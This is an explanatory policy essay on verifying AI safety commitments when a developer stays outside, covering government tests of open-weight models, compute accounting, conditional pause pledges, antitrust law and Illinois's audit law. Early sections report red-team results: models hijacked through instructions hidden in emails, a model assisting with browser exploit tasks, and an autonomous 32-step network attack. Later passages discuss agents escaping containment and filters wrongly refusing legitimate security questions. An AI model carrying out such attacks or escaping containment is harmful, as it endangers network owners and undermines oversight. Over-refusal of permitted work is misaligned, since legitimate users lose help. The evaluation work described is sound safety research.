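The Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) three weeks later. The assessment gives no sign that Z.ai had refused to cooperate, but CAISI didn't need the company's help. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on servers it controlled, without using Z.ai's own service. To check its set-up, it repeated two tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got the same results. It then added its own tests, including PortBench, a programming test that it keeps private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

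Z.ai had ranked GLM-5.2 between two Anthropic models, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, in coding ability. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.8 scored 61%. Across all subjects, CAISI found GLM-5.2 similar to an OpenAI model from six months earlier.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack on part of the Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. But CAISI tried 31 publicly known ways of hijacking an agent, for example by hiding instructions in an email, and none worked.

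Because the weights are public, others can repeat such tests. UK AISI also found GLM-5.2 similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on short cyber tasks, but closer to the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. Independent confirmation like this is hard to get for a participant's unreleased model, which only one evaluator may have seen.

It matters who does the testing, because a government has an interest in how a foreign rival's models score. When CAISI published its first tests of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, the US Commerce Secretary announced that "American AI dominates". CAISI later reduced the risk of bias by committing to a list of tests before it saw the results, and the agreement with UK AISI is also reassuring.

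A verifier learns less when it cannot run the model freely. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) assesses a model from the Chinese company Moonshot a few days before the planned release of its weights. The hosting arrangements limited the two agencies to a selection of cyber tests, so their overall estimate relied on a single benchmark of 41 tasks and had a wider margin of error. Kimi K3 scored 32% on that benchmark and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. GLM-5.2 had scored 21% on the same benchmark in CAISI's own report, so a gap of two or three points between models means little.

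Even with this limited access, testers saw Kimi K3 complete all 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended business systems by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

If E keeps its weights private, the verifier can only test E's products as a customer. If a product helps with an attack, the verifier may be unable to tell whether the safeguard was badly designed or a later round of training removed it.

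### What the company publishes

An outside developer's own documents are the easiest evidence to get, but they may give the wrong impression even if they are accurate. CAISI (2026) compared its tests of DeepSeek's V4 Pro with the results DeepSeek had published. By DeepSeek's figures, the model was about as capable as American models released two months earlier, but in CAISI's tests it was level with one released eight months earlier.

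CAISI had reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores, so the difference need not come from false reporting. On that benchmark, a public set of science questions, V4 Pro scored 90% and Opus 4.6 scored 91%. On PortBench, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. DeepSeek could choose which benchmarks to report.

To combine many tests into one measure, CAISI uses a method that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

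p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. After rescaling, V4 Pro's ability came out at 800 and GPT-5.5's at 1,260. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 would be expected to solve it about 93% of the time.

Companies have commercial reasons to publish flattering results about their models' abilities, and fewer reasons to publish results about safety. Z.ai reported no results on GLM-5.2's cyber abilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. A verifier that relied on published results would probably overestimate a model's abilities and learn very little about its risks.

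Documents also show what E has promised to do. If E publishes a policy that staff look into every blocked connection within a day, the public can hold E to that policy, but nobody outside E can tell whether staff looked into a particular connection.

### Chips, data centres and cloud records

Large-scale AI work needs thousands of specialised chips, and other companies make, ship, house and power them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been peer reviewed, discusses what a verifier could learn from these dependencies. Satellite images might reveal a large undeclared data centre. Suppliers' records could show who bought the equipment, and financial audits could show whether a company's spending matches the work it reports.

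This evidence gives an upper limit on what E can do. Suppose sellers' records show that E owns 20,000 advanced chips. Those chips can provide at most 14.4 million chip-hours in 30 days, so E could not have completed a 20-million-chip-hour training run on its own machines in that time. But neither sales records nor satellite images would show whether the chips were training a new model, serving customers or standing idle.

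A cloud company knows more about the chips it rents out. It can count them, record how long the customer used them and measure how much power they drew. Baker and colleagues write that such measurements may show whether a customer was training a model or running one. The measurements are too coarse to show whether the work broke a rule, such as one on what kind of training is allowed. If E also owns data centres, the cloud company's records cover only part of E's work.

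### Reports from staff

Employees can know about all three objects of verification, including models that are never released, and a large project involves many employees. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in companies' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google's Gemini. Suppliers, builders and maintenance workers may also know about an undeclared data centre.

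One proposed programme would have the relevant employees visit a verifier's office regularly, all for the same length of time, so that their employer could not tell who had reported something. Employees could also check the company's declarations against what they knew. But a developer that stays outside would have to agree to send its employees. Without its cooperation, a government could still protect or pay people who come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023.

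Whistleblowing is much better at revealing a violation than at confirming that none has occurred. If nobody at E reports anything, E may be following the rules, its staff may be loyal or frightened, or only a few people may know of a violation. Baker and colleagues add that there may be fewer people to ask as AI takes over more of the work.

### Accounting for computing use

Outside evidence can limit what E's chips could have done. To find out what they actually did, a verifier needs access to the data centres, so E would have to agree or its government would have to insist. Baker and colleagues describe how this might work between states that do not trust each other. Their methods cover work that uses thousands of advanced chips for several months. Companies would confidentially declare which large clusters they owned and what they used them for, and a verifier would check four claims:

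- The declared work took place as described.
- The declared work followed the rules.
- The declared clusters did no other large-scale work.
- The company has no large clusters that it failed to declare.

Checking that a cluster did no other work is partly arithmetic. One of the proposed methods compares the chip-hours available with those that the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × utilisation)

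Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and declares a training run of 1.08 × 10²⁵ operations. Each chip can do at most 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour. The verifier assumes that the chips do useful work at 50% of that peak speed, a utilisation rate that companies commonly achieve in training. The declared run then accounts for 6 million chip-hours. The other 1.2 million, equivalent to about 1,670 chips running all month, are unexplained.

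The company may have done nothing wrong. If its engineers achieved only 42% utilisation, the training run needed all 7.2 million chip-hours. A verifier will therefore suspect some honest companies if it assumes high utilisation, and miss some undeclared work if it assumes low utilisation.

Power measurements could narrow the uncertainty, since the verifier could compare the chips' electricity use over time with the pattern expected from the declared work. But the relationship between power and computation is complicated. Meta found, for instance, that the speed of training Llama 3 varied by 1% to 2% with the time of day.

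#### What the hardware and sites would have to provide

Each data centre would need power meters, perhaps one per server, in housings that show whether anyone has tampered with them. It might also need cameras and devices that sample the data passing between chips. The verifier would rerun random parts of the declared work on a separate "trusted cluster" to confirm that the work took place. The verifier would supply and operate this cluster, while the company would control what information left the room. In another version, the company's chips would produce signed records of their own work.

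*Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a report on a proposed security device for AI chips, describes what would have to happen before the chips reached a data centre. Rival states would need to agree on the device's design and oversee its production. An international body would keep a register of chip factories, data centres and relevant chips, including older chips without the device.

Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one device in every thousand and a batch contained 1,000 compromised ones, they would have about a 63% chance of finding at least one of those (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Aarne and Petrie would therefore combine this inspection with several other checks.

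#### What is not ready

Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need less preparation than the technical methods, which Baker and colleagues expect to remain unreliable until researchers have made substantial progress. Existing AI chips have some of the necessary security features, but researchers have repeatedly broken similar features, sometimes on small budgets. Replacing 4 million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Companies could instead add external meters to existing chips, but nobody has a complete method for working out from the readings what the chips did. The most thorough devices for sampling data would require new networking hardware.

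Progress since then has been mostly in planning. At a later workshop in Berkeley, about 40 researchers and representatives of companies and other organisations largely agreed on a first design, but they were still planning small demonstrations. The design adds devices to existing data centres and analyses their data in a closed cluster. Governments' tests of released models have advanced much further, perhaps because they need neither new hardware nor an agreement with anyone.

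### Work moved to an unverified partner

Outsiders also make it harder to check participants. Suppose a regime allows each participant to train on at most 12,000 chips. A owns 10,000, and the verifier accounts for every hour they ran. If A is also training on 4,000 chips at E, an outsider, it is over the limit even though the report on its own data centres is accurate. Such leakage may raise the risk of an accident, and it makes A's audit less informative.

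Tests of A's model are just as useful wherever A trained it. The connection rule is more vulnerable, because if E runs agents for A, their blocked connections will not appear in A's logs. Limits on pace or scale are the most vulnerable, since they depend on the total amount of work.

Aarne and Petrie make a similar distinction. Unregistered computing power elsewhere does not matter if the aim is only to show that a particular company did nothing dangerous with particular machines, but they think most real policy goals require some assurance about every relevant developer in the world. Baker and colleagues likewise want commitments from all states that host large amounts of computing power, because a state outside an agreement could rent its chips to a party inside it.

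They also argue that a regime is only about as strong as its weakest check. Suppose the verifier has a 90% chance of noticing undeclared work in A's data centres but only a 20% chance of noticing it at a partner's. B should give more weight to the 20% when deciding how far to trust A, because a company that meant to break the rules would prefer to do it where there was less scrutiny.

Most work done at a partner will have an innocent explanation, because AI developers rent computing power and hire contractors for ordinary commercial reasons. A contract with E is therefore not evidence that A has broken a rule. The people running the regime need to know how much work the contract covers and whether anyone has checked that work.

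A regime would have to cover all the computing power a participant uses, whoever owns it, to notice work that has moved. In the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, AI companies and cloud companies would both make declarations, which the verifier could compare. If A declared that it rented 4,000 chips and the cloud company's records showed 5,500, the verifier could ask about the other 1,500. An outsider like E makes no declaration to compare, so A would have to get E's permission for the verifier to inspect the work E does for A. Without that permission, the audit report should list the work as unverified.

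The verifier would also need to see large payments to partners. Suppose A pays E $200 million a year for "research services". At $2 per chip-hour, a price that Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, that is enough to rent about 11,400 chips for a year. The payment may have been for something other than chips, but it is large enough to justify asking for the contract.

The regime would also need to track models moving into and out of A, by recording which outside organisations hold copies of A's models and how each model that A uses was trained. A's declared computing could not account for a model that E had trained. Research findings are harder to trace, because an idea from E's experiments could reach A in a conversation and leave no record of the computing used to produce it.

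These checks work best when a lot of work has moved. A few hundred chips at a partner could fall within the margin of error, even though they might be enough to run many agents without a filter. The regime would then depend mainly on staff at A or E to report the move.

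## What should participants do when a rival stays outside?

Suppose developers A to D have accepted the regime's checks and developer E has refused them. The participants could keep following the regime anyway. They could take only the precautions that burden them little, and promise to do more once E does the same. Or they could drop some precautions on the grounds that E has already made them pointless. There are serious arguments for each option, and the best choice depends largely on which danger a precaution is meant to reduce.

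### Acting alone

Amodei writes that Anthropic has tried to start a "race to the top", in which developers compete on safety, by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. If cautious customers and good researchers prefer A because independent evaluators work there, E has to offer something similar to keep its own. E's managers will also find it harder to tell their board that independent evaluation is unworkable once evaluators have spent a year inside A without leaking its secrets.

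Acting alone also prevents the least willing company from having a veto. In the earlier accident example, auditing developers A to D delivered 79% of the benefit of auditing all five. If each of the four had waited for E, they would have lost that entire benefit.

In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI accepted embedded evaluators soon after Anthropic did, which gives this view some support. But OpenAI also had to reassure the public after the Hugging Face attack, and critics thought its terms were too narrow, so its decision is weak evidence that E would follow.

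Acting first is also risky. In the invented payoffs used earlier, a lone participant loses 5, while everyone gets 0 if nobody takes part. If A's example attracts two more developers, A gains 1, and if it attracts all four, A gains 7. If the only other possibility is that nobody follows, A comes out ahead on average only when the chance of attracting two followers is above 83%, or the chance of attracting all four is above 42%. A developer that benefits a lot from its own audit can act first at much lower odds.

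### Acting only if rivals do the same

A conditional commitment is a promise to act only if rivals verifiably do the same. The case for it is strongest when the action is to slow down. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes an essay on self-improving AI that Anthropic published in June 2026. Anthropic argued that a pause by one developer "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the missing wider deliberation. It added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if the least cautious developers caught up.

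A leader that waits alone can still delay a dangerous capability slightly. Suppose developer A would build a model with that capability in January, B in February, C in March, D in April and E in May. If only A waits, the capability arrives in February, a month later than it would have. If A, B, C and D all wait, it arrives in May, a delay of four months. If everyone except B waits, the delay is only one month. A group can delay the capability by at most its lead over the fastest outsider, and the delay may be shorter if customers and staff move to that outsider in the meantime.

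A four-month lead over an outsider may not give participants enough time for safety work. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, provided developers spend it on that work. Participants don't have that long if the outsider is only a few months behind.

Felstead illustrates the problem with an open letter from 2023, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked every developer to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no developer paused. He argues that this was because each company doubted the others would follow. That is probably part of the explanation, but some companies may have thought a pause would be useless. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models then were too weak to teach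 researchers much about the dangers of later ones.

If a promise binds developers only when all of them take part, any one of them can release the others by refusing. And if each company judges for itself whether that condition is met, a participant that wants to speed up can find reasons to decide that it isn't.

### What Anthropic promises if rivals are careful

Anthropic used to promise more without conditions. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that its earlier policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required, and committed the company to pause if those safeguards were not in place. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, separated what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic said that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest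 protections would set the pace", and responsible developers would lose the ability to do safety research.

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations. The last row of the table describes a situation that those commitments don't cover.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
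| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed those competitors' safety, delaying if necessary |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |
| A competitor has or will soon have such a model, and its safety is poor or unknown | No commitment to delay |

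A careless outsider at the frontier puts Anthropic in the last row. The second row requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, so one developer like E would remove the commitment to delay even if three other rivals had excellent safeguards. Even a careful E could have this effect if it refused all checks, because Anthropic might be unable to get strong evidence about it. An outsider far behind does not have this effect, because the policy counts only competitors that have a highly capable model or soon will.

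In April, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other situations. Version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, says it would "strongly consider" doing so. This is a statement of intent, so rivals cannot rely on it as they could on a commitment.

#### Who decides whether the condition holds

Anthropic itself decides which situation applies. It expects that it will often lack the information to be sure, and will then use its best judgement. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what the company does next.

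Anthropic also defines the trigger. Under version 3.4, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times their cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a large part of the reason. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version clarifies that steady progress does not count, even if progress would have slowed sharply without AI tools. Anthropic admits that the threshold has been hard to define, so the revisions may be innocent. Still, a rival that trusts the promise would also have to trust Anthropic's future definitions.

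Outsiders will be able to see some of the reasoning. If Anthropic publishes a heavily redacted risk report on a highly capable model, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The reviewer can disagree with the decision but cannot overturn it.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic employee who took much of the responsibility for the change defended it. The employee wrote that the company had always been able to revise its policy, and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The employee also accepted that Anthropic was to blame for giving the impression that it had bound itself to pause alone. One commenter replied that the old text was clearly unconditional, and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both can be right, because a company can reserve the power to change a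 promise and still weaken the promise a great deal by using that power.

#### The June statement and OpenAI's charter

In its June essay, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause temporarily if other developers near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner", which is weaker than a commitment. It also set demanding conditions for a credible pause. Several well-resourced developers in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to verify that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to specify what would start and end the pause and who would settle disputes. Anthropic did not say who would set these rules or whether one refusal would prevent a pause.

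OpenAI's charter makes a different kind of conditional promise, which *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) calls the Assist Clause. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting" it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years. OpenAI has not defined a safety-conscious project, and the charter names no independent judge. A developer that stays outside a verification regime would find it harder to qualify because it would have less evidence to show. The clause therefore lets a lagging company stop competing with a careful leader, but gives it no reason to slow down when the leader is careless.

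### Relaxing when a rival has released the same risk

The argument for relaxing precautions is that a precaution is only as valuable as the harm it prevents. If E has published a model that helps with cyberattacks, and attackers can easily switch to it, A's refusal to help protects nobody, as in the earlier misuse example when every would-be attacker went to E.

Meanwhile, A's safeguards still block some legitimate use. If its filter wrongly refuses 1% of 10 million legitimate security questions a month, 100,000 questions go unanswered, many of them from people trying to defend their own systems. Some of these customers will move to E, so the least careful developer earns more and A has less money for safety research.

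Some companies have accepted at least part of this argument. Homewood and colleagues found that Meta and OpenAI define acceptable risk partly by what competitors have deployed. Anthropic allows what it calls marginal risk analysis, in which it argues that its models add relatively little to the risk that other companies' models unavoidably pose.

Anthropic has attached conditions to that argument. If it considers the industry's overall risk high and uses a marginal analysis to justify going ahead, it must publish how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, and what benefits it expects. It must also describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the analysis plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both agree, in addition to the chief executive. Anthropic also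 promises to admit when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers.

These conditions make it harder to relax quietly, but they do not solve the basic problem that every developer can make the same argument. In the accident example, the yearly chance of an accident somewhere is 9.6% if nobody accepts verification. Without A, it would be 7.8%. A can truthfully say that it adds less than two percentage points to a risk that comes mostly from other companies, and so can B, C, D and E. If everyone accepts this reasoning, nobody takes the precautions that would together reduce the risk to 2.5%.

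The argument is also much weaker for accidents than for misuse, because E's carelessness does not make A's agents any less likely to escape. If A to D stopped containing their agents properly because E didn't contain its own, the yearly chance of an accident would rise from 3.9% back to 9.6%.

Even for misuse, a participant has to be sure that the outside rival's model is as capable as its own before it removes safeguards. DeepSeek's own figures put its V4 Pro model about six months closer to the best American models than CAISI's tests did. A company that relied on DeepSeek's figures might have removed safeguards from a model that no outsider could yet match.

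An outsider can even be a reason for more caution. Anthropic recommends that developers across the industry protect their model weights against the strongest likely attackers that are not bound by a credible safety regime. Developers inside such a regime would not have to treat each other as threats. If E refuses to join, A may therefore need better security than if everyone took part.

### Which steps one company can take

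Amodei's September plan combines unilateral and conditional action. It has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Embedded evaluators, to which a single company can commit. Amodei also called on governments to require them of other frontier developers.
- Coordination among companies in democratic countries on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei says that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
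- Coordination between democratic and authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify each other's compliance.

If E refuses evaluators, A's evaluators can still find faults at A. At the second step, the others could lose their lead because of E's refusal, unless a government compels E to take part. That government may be unable to compel a foreign developer, which is why Amodei adds a third step.

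Embedding evaluators first also makes it easier to limit the pace of development later. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and regards them as the key to verifying any limit on pace. If developer B has promised to wait only while developer A waits, B needs someone inside A to confirm that A has not started a new training run. A can provide that evidence before B promises anything.

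### How coordinated pausing would work

*Coordinated Pausing*, written in 2023 by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a conditional commitment in more detail. Its trigger is a failed test, so unlike the pause proposed in the open letter, it would stop only certain work and only when there was a specific reason. Suppose tests show that A's new model can break into hospital networks without help. The scheme has five steps:

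1. Someone tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, and A's model fails.
2. A stops training and deploying that model and similar ones. It restricts access to similar models already in use, and does not publish research that would help others build them.
3. The other developers learn of the failure from A, from a public announcement or through a third party. They then pause the same kinds of work on similar models.
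4. A isolates the model, protects it against theft and finds out why it failed. It then tries to make the model safer and adds controls, such as releasing it in stages.
5. Work resumes once the model meets a safety threshold, which might be stricter than the threshold that triggered the pause.

Alaga and Schuett leave some of the hardest questions open, including how dangerous a capability must be to trigger a pause and which models count as similar. If "similar" means the same size and design, C might have to stop work on a model that could not carry out an attack. If it means the same demonstrated capabilities, C can continue until its model has the dangerous capability too. Participants would also have to stop publishing the weights of frontier models in order to restrict access, as the second step requires.

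The four versions introduced earlier differ in who enforces the pause, and therefore in what E can do by staying outside.

| Version | Who checks compliance | Who lets work resume | What E can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nobody formally, so it depends on whistleblowers and public pressure | Each developer | Continue, and accept the bad publicity |
| Pausing agreement | The other developers, with penalties in the contract | The developers together | Continue without a penalty, since it has signed nothing |
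| Mutual auditor | One auditor | The auditor | Continue, and keep its own test failures private |
| Legal requirement | A regulator | The regulator | Continue only if it is outside the regulator's reach or breaks the law |

Even the voluntary version may have some effect on E, because the public can put pressure on E whether or not it has signed. Once people know that A's model can attack hospitals and that four companies have stopped similar work, E will have to explain why it hasn't. But Alaga and Schuett consider the voluntary version the weakest, and warn that a single developer outside it might be enough to cause severe harm.

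A pausing agreement binds its members more firmly, though a member could still pay the penalty instead of pausing. If A to D pause for 60 days, E gains 60 days on all of them. The penalty would have to exceed the value of those 60 days to keep a member from continuing as E does.

Alaga and Schuett think a mutual auditor comes close to the best balance between what would benefit society and what developers might accept. Each developer would sign its own contract with the auditor, which would tell the other developers if one failed its tests. The tests would be consistent, and the auditor could partly monitor the pause because it would already have access to the models. However, Alaga and Schuett expect developers to accept such a powerful auditor only if their main competitors do too, so E's refusal could prevent the scheme from starting.

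If it did start, E would probably not receive the auditor's warnings, because the right to them comes from the contract. Secrecy would make it harder for E to copy the dangerous capability, but E also wouldn't know that its next model might have the same capability.

Using several auditors would let developers choose between them, but would make it harder to agree on what counts as a failure. It might also tempt a developer that was behind, such as D, to submit a model it expected to fail, triggering a pause so that it could catch up. The pause would help E most, since E would be the only developer still working.

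In a survey of 51 experts from around the time *Coordinated Pausing* appeared, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The question did not cover what a developer should do if a competitor carried on.

### Why a pause may break American antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a major US competition law, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harm to competition, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn a few kinds of agreement "per se", without considering any justification. An agreement between competitors to limit output is a standard example, and four AI companies that agree to stop developing certain products could appear to have made one.

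Felstead, who researches competition law, points out that the terms that make a pause effective are also evidence of an agreement. Suppose A, B, C and D sign a contract to pause for 60 days after any failed test. An auditor confirms that each has paused, and a company that cheats pays $500 million. The companies can trust each other because the terms are specific, verified and enforceable. Anyone suing them could prove the agreement with the contract and the auditor's reports. A vague understanding would be harder to prove, but no developer would risk losing its lead by relying on one.

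The legal risk differs between the four versions. Voluntary pausing carries little risk, because each company decides alone and Section 1 applies only to agreements. A pausing agreement carries the most. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor are easier to defend, though B would still stop work because A failed a test, much as it would under a direct agreement. A legal requirement largely removes the risk, because companies that pause to obey the law are not conspiring.

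OpenAI's Assist Clause might also cause legal trouble. OpenAI could lawfully decide by itself to stop competing, but it could hardly assist a rival without the rival's consent. If the rival consented, the two would have an agreement under which one of them left the market.

The companies would argue that a pause protects the public. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, where an association said competitive bidding would lead to dangerous engineering. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought their products. But a company would have to risk years of litigation to find out, and successful plaintiffs can collect three times their losses.

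A promise of leniency from the federal authorities would not rule out antitrust suits either, since private plaintiffs and state attorneys general can bring their own cases. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, lists legal difficulties besides antitrust, including trade secrets, export controls and directors' duties to their companies.

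### Exemption, guidance or a new law

*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, endorsed variations of his proposals within hours. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes Amodei's request as narrow, but Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown.

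OpenAI took a different position in public. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said it had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said he would be "deeply suspicious" of requests for an exemption because he thought the companies were asking for barriers against challengers. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse.

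Other current and former officials argued that existing law leaves enough room for developers to collaborate on safety. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who was then running the division, offered to meet with any frontier developer that had a concern. He also alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to break the law.

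That helps with much of what a verification regime does. If A warns B about a flaw that lets agents past a filter, it shares roughly the kind of technical information the 2014 statement covers. An agreement that both will wait 90 days before using a new model is different, because it concerns when competitors develop their products.

Companies that want more certainty could ask the Justice Department for a business review, in which the department gives its view of a specific proposal. That could help with a single, well-defined scheme, though a favourable view would not bind private plaintiffs.

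Congress could adapt two existing laws. One, from 2015, exempts the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. A bill from Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would give AI companies a similar exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempted theft by Chinese companies. As NDTV Profit describes it, the bill concerns sharing information, so one company could warn another under it, but the two would still have no clear right to agree on a pause.

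The other law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures under the rule of reason. It can also limit damages to the actual loss, so the customers in the earlier example would receive $1 billion instead of $3 billion. But the Act excludes agreements that restrict output. Felstead suggests that Congress allow such restrictions when they respond to a specific danger, last for a limited time and are open to review.

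The Justice Department and the FTC could also say how they would judge a pause. They issued general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024, over the dissent of Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner. In 2026 they opened a joint inquiry into replacing the guidelines, and several submissions asked for protection for safety work between AI developers. In July, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) described the update as still in progress. On 17 November, the Chamber was still asking experts in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether a coordinated slowdown fitted within existing law or needed clearer guidance.

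Felstead considers legislation the cleanest solution, though the least likely in the near term. A, B, C and D would not need an agreement with each other if a statute required developers to stop work when a model passed a dangerous threshold. The statute could also apply to E, which no contract among the other four can bind.

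## Can law, insurers and buyers bring outsiders in?

In the five-developer example, E gets 12 by staying outside while the other four take part, and 7 by joining them. Anyone who wants E to join has to close the gap of 5. A law can require E to join, a reward can raise the value of joining, and the loss of customers, chips or insurance can lower the value of staying outside.

Rewards are expensive because they also go to developers that would have joined anyway. Paying slightly more than 5 to each of five participants costs about 25. A fine that works costs much less because nobody has to pay it, but E must believe that it would be fined if it stayed outside. If E thinks the chance of a fine is only 50%, the fine has to exceed 10.

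| Means | What changes for E | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois audit law | Refusing an audit becomes illegal | Signed, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Safety duties apply whether or not E signs the Code | In force |
| California's SB 813 | An audit may help E in court | Signed, with criteria due by 2028 |
| Federal testing with power to block | E cannot release a model that fails | Proposed |
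| Insurance mandate | E needs an insurer's approval to operate | Proposed |
| Chip controls on China | A Chinese developer gets fewer chips, audited or not | In force, with tighter bills proposed |

### Illinois requires audits from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It is the first American law to require annual independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices, according to Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law*. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill and that it passed the state House 110 to 0.

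Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, "large frontier developers" must hire an auditor every year from 1 January 2028, or from 90 days after they first qualify if that is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

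Three kinds of developer can escape the audit:

- **Developers with low revenue.** They must publish basic facts about their models and report serious incidents, but they need no auditor. If a start-up's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it qualifies in January 2029 and the audit duty begins that April.
- **Developers that use less computing power.** At half their peak speed, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example would need about 231 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. A developer with more efficient methods could build an equally dangerous model and stay below the line.
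- **Developers beyond the state's practical reach.** The law covers any developer whose models are accessible to people in Illinois, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. But the state would struggle to collect a fine from a foreign company with no American assets.

The audit is also fairly narrow. It checks whether the developer complies with the Act, which includes following the safety framework the developer wrote for itself. A vague framework therefore makes the audit easier to pass. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it. An Illinois audit might examine the document written for the law rather than the one that guides the company's decisions.

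The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither can have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result, but the developer can still look for a lenient firm. TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that the law requires private firms to make subjective judgements without national standards. The bill's House sponsor, Daniel Didech, replied that small specialist firms and large accounting firms could already do the work. These firms may be able to check paperwork, but there is less evidence that they could tell whether a developer's containment tests are any good.

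A developer that fails to get an audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. In August, Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*). At that rate, it takes in $3 million in about 24 minutes. A large company will probably comply anyway, because openly breaking the law would worry its customers and board, but the fine adds little incentive.

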